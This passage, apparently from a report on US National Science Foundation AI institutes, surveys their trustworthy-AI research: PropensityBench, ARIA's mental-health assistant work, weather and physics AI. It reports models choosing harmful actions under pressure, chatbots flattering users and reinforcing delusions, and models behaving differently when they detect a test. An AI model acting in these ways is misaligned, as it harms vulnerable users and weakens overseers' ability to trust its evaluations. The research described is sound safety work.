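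The effect of pressure is harder to measure. A model had at most 12 turns without pressure but up to 156 in a full test, so some of the extra failures may reflect more chances to fail. Pressure still seems to matter, because for some models more than 90 percent of failures came immediately after a new message. The broken safe tool also makes the test harsher than much real work, where a model could wait for someone to fix the problem. Even so, a model could always give up, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the pressure levels.

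Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its failure rate. Twelve models are too few to settle that question, and developers have since replaced most of them with more capable ones. It is also unclear whether a model that detects a simulation behaves as it would with real tools.

PropensityBench fully meets the definition of AI safety research. Meta used it to test Muse Spark, which handles text, images, audio and video, before releasing the model in 2026, according to TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model*. This shows that a major developer considered the test worth running, but not that the results changed the model or its release.

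### Law, policy and NIST

Some of the institute's legal research concerns copyright. When AI companies defend their use of protected works, a case may depend on whether two works are "substantially similar" and whether the new one transforms the old. Reyna and Sarah Edelson of Cornell and Robert Brauneis of GW planned experiments on how potential jurors judge these questions. Some participants would read about works with the same overall feel, and others about works that share exact details. The researchers would also vary the explanation of how a computer transforms its source material, and measure judgments of similarity, transformation and trust. This work could improve how courts handle such cases, but the harm at issue is the loss of a creator's rights or income, so it is not safety research.

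A 2025 project by Zoe Szajnfarber of GW deals much more directly with safety. Szajnfarber set out to study how more mature fields divide responsibility for safety among people who handle different risks at different levels, and to apply the lessons to AI, where many governance plans focus on the model or its data. In 2026, another team received a grant to study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., put general principles about AI into practice. The team plans to produce guidance for cities and counties.

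TRAILS has sought influence in Congress from the start. It has held workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill, and one of its first grants paid for a prototype website to help policymakers find relevant research. A changed law or regulation would be better evidence of influence than these activities.

When NSF announced TRAILS, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said that the ability to measure trustworthiness was limited and that the institute could help. TRAILS's website still says that NIST officials "will collaborate" on the measurement and certification work that NSF had asked for in the 2021 theme. NIST has provided money, and the program for the 2026 conference lists two of its staff as speakers, one on public participation in evaluation and the other on voluntary governance. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* reported that a GW team also planned to use NIST's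 protocols in a guide for students and teachers who build software with language models. In that case NIST influenced TRAILS, but there is less evidence that TRAILS has influenced NIST.

### A change of language

In the 2023 announcement, which AI Institutes published, NSF contrasted TRAILS's focus on ethics, human rights and marginalized communities with AI driven mainly by technological innovation. According to the award's abstract, TRAILS would also focus especially on education for "historically marginalized and minoritized groups".

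By July 2025, the emphasis had changed. UMIACS (2025) described the aim as encouraging "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. The current research page mentions opportunities for "all Americans" to shape AI and benefit from it. In August 2026, TRAILS described its goal as AI that is trustworthy, accountable and "aligned with society's needs".

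TRAILS's projects have changed less than its language. The 2024 grants included work on racial and geographic disparities in schools, and one of the 2026 grants is meant to help prepare a more diverse public health workforce. TRAILS's GW website also still includes the original mission, with its aim of "centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI".

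## Other institutes that work on trust, security and alignment

TRAILS approaches trustworthy AI mainly through the people AI affects, while five other institutes do so through particular uses of AI. Researchers at those five worry about quite different failures.

| Institute | Lead institution | Funding | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ES | University of Oklahoma | About $20 million from 2020, not renewed | Weather and coastal forecasts |
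| ACTION | University of California, Santa Barbara | $16 million to $20 million from 2023 | Cyber defense |
| AI-SDM | Carnegie Mellon University | $16 million to $20 million from 2023 | Public decisions |
| ARIA | Brown University | $20 million from 2025 | Assistants for mental health |
| IAIFI, second award | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | About $24.9 million from 2026 | Physics |

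### AI2ES and the weather forecaster

AI2ES is the AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography. NSF almost certainly funded it under the trustworthy-AI theme of its 2019 round, because none of the other five themes fits weather research.

The institute approached trustworthy AI by starting with the user. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a storm warning may have little time and several computer models that disagree. A new AI model adds another prediction, and the forecaster has to judge whether to believe it that day. According to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF advances artificial intelligence research with new nationwide institutes*, the Oklahoma team therefore combined AI researchers and atmospheric and ocean scientists with specialists in risk communication. NSF says the team worked directly with users while trying to make weather AI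 more accurate, reliable and clear.

Weather is a good subject for research on trust because researchers can compare a forecast with the actual weather within hours or days. They can then check whether forecasters relied on a model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong, which is much harder with a chatbot that gives personal advice. But the most dangerous storms are rare, so forecasters have the least experience with a model in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

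The institute's leaders have mostly given the press figures about training. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, one of the seven universities involved, the NSF award supported roughly 50 students, ten of whom came from a community college. The students gave more than 100 presentations and won 14 awards. These figures matter for the workforce, but they don't show whether anyone received a better weather warning.

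### The end of AI2ES's funding

NSF declined to give AI2ES a second award in 2025. Its director, Amy McGovern, told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES". She argued that small grants to one or two researchers cannot make people at different universities work together the way a large award does. NSF did not explain the decision. Its spokesperson praised the first institutes, said the agency remained committed to the program and added that additional award actions "remain possible, subject to appropriations."

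The original award had run its planned five years, and McGovern had another year to spend what remained of it. National Public Radio host Ailsa Chang suggested a cancellation, however, when she introduced Riddle's *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (2025) by saying that the Trump administration had "cut off" the money.

Politics may still have played a part. The administration had proposed large cuts to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, including eliminating NOAA's entire research office. But NSF renewed three institutes from the same cohort that year, so it was choosing among them. Nobody outside NSF can tell whether the reviewers rated AI2ES lower, NSF ran short of money or weather research had become unwelcome.

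Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired after about 35 years at NOAA, expects the agency to depend more on private companies, which already do much of the work on AI forecasting. He said AI2ES had worked to make sure forecasters and the public would understand and trust AI forecasts. Companies also have good reason to work on trust, but less reason to publish the conditions under which forecasters should ignore their products.

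### ARIA and the vulnerable user

The five-year award for ARIA, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, began in October 2025. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown, leads the institute. Its partners include Dartmouth College, Carnegie Mellon, the Santa Fe Institute and Data & Society, a research organization in New York.

NSF almost certainly funded ARIA under "Strengthening AI", the 2023 theme. HigherGov's copy of the award record lists the 2023 solicitation but no theme. However, ARIA's three lines of research are grounding, "instructability" and alignment, which are the three goals that NSF required. Capital One had also offered to help pay for one award under that theme, and it is contributing $1 million to ARIA. NSF had also suggested mental health as a possible subject.

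Pavlick chose mental health because she thinks it contains the hardest problems in AI. An assistant that talks to people in distress has to understand the person, predict how its words will affect them and explain the reasons for its advice. The need is also immediate because people already take such problems to ordinary chatbots. In the short term, her team hopes to develop safeguards against replies that reinforce delusions or increase someone's distress. The team will also ask which systems nobody should build, according to Brown University (2025).

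ARIA's long-term plan depends on a more doubtful premise. When Brown announced the institute, it said language models predict words without any model of the world or grasp of cause and effect. Many researchers would dispute that, because a system can form internal representations of the world while learning to predict text about it. If ordinary training keeps improving these abilities, ARIA's new kinds of model will matter less. The institute's methods for testing assistants would be useful either way.

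### How ARIA plans to measure alignment

According to the award abstract, which Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health has published, the researchers will first define precisely what it means for an assistant to be aligned. They will then turn the definitions into things they can compute or test in experiments, and finally develop metrics that remain reliable in complicated ethical and social situations.

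The first step, defining alignment, may be the hardest. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her coworkers are plotting against her. Agreeing pleases her but may strengthen a delusion, while flatly contradicting her may make her stop talking to the assistant and leave her with nobody else. Researchers have to decide whether the assistant should serve her present wishes, her long-term health or a clinician's judgment. Only then can they decide what to measure, such as how firmly she holds the belief a week later or whether she has contacted someone who can help.

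ARIA also plans to test assistants on simulated people, which ARIA's *Advancing AI that improves human wellbeing* calls "crash test dummies". These simulations are valuable because researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot, but they can run thousands of conversations between it and a simulated patient. The results may not carry over to real patients, however. A language model playing a patient may be more articulate and easier to persuade than a real one, and a capable assistant may detect that it is talking to a simulation and behave differently. ARIA would have to compare its simulated patients with records of real conversations before relying on them.

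At ARIA's launch event in November 2025, the team discussed turning its measures into ratings like those in *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests household products (Brown University, 2025). Clinics and patients could use such ratings without understanding the research behind them. But developers would have a reason to train their products for the test, so ARIA would need to keep changing it.

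### How people come to depend on chatbots

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study with ARIA funding, shows what a measure of alignment could miss. It followed people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eighteen people gave interviews at the start. Over six months, eight kept diaries for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

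Most participants had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One realized it only when a conversation upset them. Many could not afford therapy or find a therapist, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued an immediate, cheap listener who did not judge them. They also described dependence, one-sided agreement with their view of events, and worries about privacy. Many carried on despite knowing the risks.

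Vecchione and colleagues conclude that tests of single replies miss much of the harm, because each reply can be acceptable while the user's reliance grows over weeks. They cite an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained that the model validated them too much. The company later admitted that it had not treated the problem as a reason to delay the launch.

The study is too small to show how common dependence is, and without a comparison group it cannot separate the effect of the chatbots from that of loneliness or untreated illness. Interviews with users are also weak evidence that companies optimize these systems for engagement. But the point about time is convincing, and for ARIA it means that a simulated patient would have to return to the same assistant for weeks, not just hold one difficult conversation.

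Two other studies help show the scope of ARIA's safety work. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), which ARIA and Google funded, covers a topic much less likely to involve serious harm. Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports that chatbots systematically violate ethical standards for mental health care. That topic is closely related to ARIA's work, but Pavlick was not on the research team.

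### ACTION, AI-SDM and systems that act

The ACTION institute, which came out of NSF's theme "Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity", studies AI agents meant to help defend computer networks. An agent could help notice unusual activity, work out whether it is an attack, choose a response or repair the damage, but the risk grows when it may act without asking. It might miss an intruder and let the attack continue, or overreact and disconnect a hospital's computers because a nurse logged in from an unfamiliar place.

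Attackers will also try to fool the agent, which makes its reliability harder to establish than that of a weather forecasting model, since storms do not adapt to the model. Work that makes agents resist such manipulation is safety research. So is work on preventing serious attacks, although methods for finding weaknesses in a network can also help attackers.

AI-SDM, the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, deals with choices that affect the public. Its researchers have studied when an AI agent should stop collecting information. *CaRT* (2025), which AI-SDM funded together with an agricultural institute, is about teaching agents built on language models to recognize when they have enough information. An agent advising on an evacuation, for example, could recommend it after one mistaken report, or keep asking for more reports until the roads flood. NSF's 2021 trustworthy-AI theme had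 called for something similar, systems that estimate their own competence. An agent that stops at the right moment can still give bad advice if its information is false or its aim is wrong.

### IAIFI and the physics of AI

Most of IAIFI's work uses AI to do physics, from sorting particle collisions to improving the detection of gravitational waves. The institute also uses physics to understand AI, which James Halverson, a physicist at Northeastern, calls "less expected" (Northeastern University, 2026). It wants to do more of this in its second phase, under the name "physics of AI", according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*.

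One established method is to build known physical laws into a neural network. The energy of an isolated molecule, for example, stays the same when the molecule rotates. An ordinary network has to learn this from many examples and may still get an unusual angle wrong. Researchers can instead design the network so that its prediction is guaranteed to be the same at every angle, including angles missing from the training data.

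A second method gets exact results from an imperfect model. IAIFI's researchers use generative AI to study quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. In calculations of this kind, a model can propose a new arrangement of the particles' fields, x′, to replace the current one, x. A separate rule then accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, [p(x′) q(x)] / [p(x) q(x′)]},

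where p is the probability of an arrangement according to physical theory and q is the probability that the model proposes it. If the rule rejects x′, the current arrangement counts once more. The rule tends to reject arrangements that the model proposes too often, so in the long run the results follow p, as long as the model can propose every possible arrangement. A poor model makes the calculation slow but does not bias the final answer.

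Such a check on a chatbot would be very useful, because people could rely on the result without trusting the model. The method works in physics because theory supplies p, up to a constant that cancels out of the formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for good advice to a person in distress, so ARIA cannot use this method.

The physics of AI is also meant to explain how networks work. In AIVO's *AI + Science*, Ziming Liu, who worked with IAIFI as a doctoral student, distinguishes using science to understand AI from using it to improve AI. Understanding AI is more promising for safety. For example, if researchers found a law that predicted when a large model would gain a new ability, developers could prepare safeguards before training it.

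### Narrow systems and highly capable models

AI2ES worked on the narrowest systems. A model that only predicts hail may be badly wrong, but only about hail, so researchers know roughly what kinds of failure to look for. IAIFI's guarantees also suit narrow scientific problems best, though a good theory of how networks learn could apply to the largest models.

*CaRT* and much of ARIA's work deal with language models, which can do many things that no one planned for. ARIA's study of emotional support involved commercial chatbots that millions of people use. ACTION's agents resemble these systems to some extent, depending on how general their underlying models are and how much they are allowed to do on their own.

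ARIA comes closest to the concerns of alignment research, but it also aims to give AI a better understanding of people and of cause and effect. This would make assistants more capable in general and could also make them better at manipulating people. Under the rule NSF used for its separate safety program, such work would not qualify if safety were only a by-product, but ARIA's work on defining and measuring alignment clearly would. ARIA also plans to develop new ways to describe what happens inside AI systems. These could help reveal a model that behaves well only during tests, although the award abstract does not mention that problem.

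### Evidence of results

IAIFI reports more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and 200 software packages since 2020. In its July 2025 announcement, NSF said that the tools and lessons from its institute for student teamwork in Colorado had benefited more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. Counts like these measure an institute's output or reach. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare storm warnings made with and without the AI guidance, or the health of similar patients who did and did not use a new assistant.

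The National Science and Technology Council's yearly report is the government's account of institutes it funds, so it is not an independent evaluation. Outside experts do help judge renewals. But NSF did not say why it turned down AI2ES, so researchers elsewhere cannot tell from the decision whether the institute's approach to trust had failed.
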